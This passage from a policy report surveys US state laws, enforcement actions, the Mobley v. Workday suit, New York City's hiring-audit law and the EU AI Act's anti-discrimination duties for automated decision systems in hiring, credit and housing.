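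Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, and under its rules an employer's testing for bias, or failure to test, is relevant to a discrimination claim. Employers in these states can face legal risk from a model even if federal agencies would not act on it.

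Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, drops that duty. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

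Colorado's law requires a company to explain an automated tool's role in an unfavourable decision, in plain language and within 30 days, according to the General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. People can correct false data and ask for a human review. The attorney general enforces the law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises it for exempting many industries and giving individuals no right to sue over violations. People can still sue for discrimination under other laws, and the bill as introduced, *SB26-189* (2026), included rules for dividing fault in such suits between a tool's developer and the company that used it.

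A refused applicant in Colorado may therefore learn more about her own case, but the new law does not require the company to look for a pattern across many cases.

### Evidence in 15 enforcement actions

Chien and colleagues' study of 15 US enforcement actions (agency cases, class actions and individual suits) shows that legal evidence can be far from a full statistical audit. Some cases needed very little data. The EEOC's case against iTutor began when a rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. Because the software contained an explicit age rule, this one pair of applications was strong evidence. The company paid $365,000 to settle.

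Tenants who sued the tenant-screening company SafeRent could point to the low scores it gave people with housing vouchers, but they could not see how it weighed its inputs. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless independent experts validated the scores. The settlement did not establish what had caused the disparity.

The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta set measurable targets. Meta had to compare the people who saw a housing advertisement with the wider audience the advertiser had chosen. By the end of 2023, the difference by sex had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the advertisements covered, and the difference by estimated race had to be no more than 10% for 81% of them. An outside reviewer checked the results. The targets make compliance easy to verify, but they cover only how Meta delivers advertisements,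 not what happens when someone responds to one.

Chien and colleagues identify five problems in the cases: finding less discriminatory models that are equally accurate, tracing bias through linked systems, measuring disparate impact, getting past barriers to information, and handling missing data on group membership. The cases show that investigators often have to make a case before they have the data a researcher would start with. Fifteen selected cases are not enough to establish how common each of the five problems is.

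### Mobley v. Workday

This lack of data is central to the most important current suit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruiting platform, and they all rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

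In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. She reasoned that if employers use a vendor's software to reject applicants for them, the vendor can be liable too. Otherwise the vendor could escape liability because it is not the employer, while each employer blamed the vendor.

In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim against Workday go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. The judge found the applicants similar enough to be notified of the case, because they all alleged that the same recommendation system had held them back. She did not decide whether the software disadvantaged older people.

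In 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that only employees, and not job applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken Workday's view, so the ruling may well be appealed. The Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion will help Workday only a little with the age claim because it did not address age.

The parties have also fought over which products and customers the case covers. In July 2025 Lin included applicants screened with HiredScore, a set of AI tools that Workday had bought, and ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched those tools on. To measure a disparity, the claimants also need applicants' ages, the scores or recommendations they received, each employer's settings and the final decisions. Employers may use the same software in different ways, so a single ratio for all of them could hide disparities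 or create false ones, as pooling did with the pymetrics data. But if the claimants have to prove a separate case for every employer, they lose much of the benefit of suing the vendor.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to make employers produce evidence before anyone sues. Since July 2023, employers in the city have been allowed to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The employer must publish a summary with impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might face a discrimination claim. The law also doesn't require testing by age or disability, or evidence that the tool predicts job performance.

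Few employers have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or carry the most weight in a decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit has no such tool, has classified its tool as exempt, or is ignoring the law.

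In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, who said auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors and who disagreed about who counts as an independent auditor. An employer that fears a bad result can also stop using a tool, or decide that the law does not cover it, before an audit becomes public.

The city's enforcement relied mainly on complaints, although applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them. The New York state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. When auditors called the city's helpline to test how it handled questions about the law, 75% of their calls did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least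 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Those 17 were only possible violations, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Mandatory publication works only if an authority can find out who uses a covered tool. A public register of tools, or a duty to file a statement explaining why a tool is exempt, would at least distinguish employers with nothing to report from those that fail to report what they should.

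### Whether the test suits algorithms better than people

Supporters of disparate impact think it suits algorithms especially well. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, largely because thousands of managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. A model applies one formula to everyone, which makes it easier to identify a particular practice and test its effect. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, adds that investigators can examine a model's objective and training data, while a manager can hide a motive or be unaware of it. Investigators can also rerun a model with altered inputs, as Kim and Eisler point out.

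A law that covers only intentional discrimination is poorly suited to algorithms, because a model has no motive and its builders may never have considered how an input affects different groups. In the statement that Husch Blackwell summarises, the former EEOC leaders therefore call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" for automated decisions.

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst argue that a model can easily pass the business necessity test because its builders choose inputs that predict an outcome the employer cares about. If the data reflect past discrimination, the employer can defend the model with the same correlation that reproduces that discrimination. A modeller can therefore justify favouring graduates of one college by showing a correlation, without giving the explanation a human manager would have to give.

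Both arguments are sound, but they concern different steps. Algorithms make it easier to prove a disparity and its cause, if the claimant can get the records, but also to claim a business justification. The comparison with alternatives therefore matters more for models than for people. It is also more practical, since a company can test hundreds of models on old data but cannot rerun last year's interviews with a different manager. The Office of Legal Counsel would demand the most from claimants at this step. If courts adopt its standard, they will give up much of the advantage algorithms offer.

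### What the EU will require, and when

The EU's AI Act relies less on lawsuits and requires companies to prepare evidence in advance about high-risk systems, including those used for credit and hiring, and keep it for the authorities. The provider has most of the duties, and a lender that builds a model for its own use is both provider and deployer.

A provider must examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Its technical documentation must state how accurate the system is for the particular groups it is meant to be used on and describe the foreseeable risks of discrimination. The provider must also monitor the system after launch, keep the documentation for ten years, and give deployers instructions that explain the system's limits.

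A deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to those groups, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

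The Act contains no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. A provider could document a ratio of 0.75 between two groups and still comply if it had examined the disparity and dealt with the risk appropriately. Providers can therefore choose a measure that suits the decision, but two authorities could judge the same disparity differently. Breaking the main duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

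Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation of July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and recruitment tools. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Because of the exemption for older systems, a company that launches a hiring model in November 2027 could avoid duties that would apply if it launched the same model a month later.

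Until then, European claimants have to rely mainly on discrimination and data-protection law. If they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove that it did not discriminate, but a rejected applicant usually has no figures to support an initial case. Once the AI Act's duties apply, authorities that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, will be able to obtain a system's documentation. If the documentation is not enough to determine whether the system discriminated, they will be able to request a technical test.
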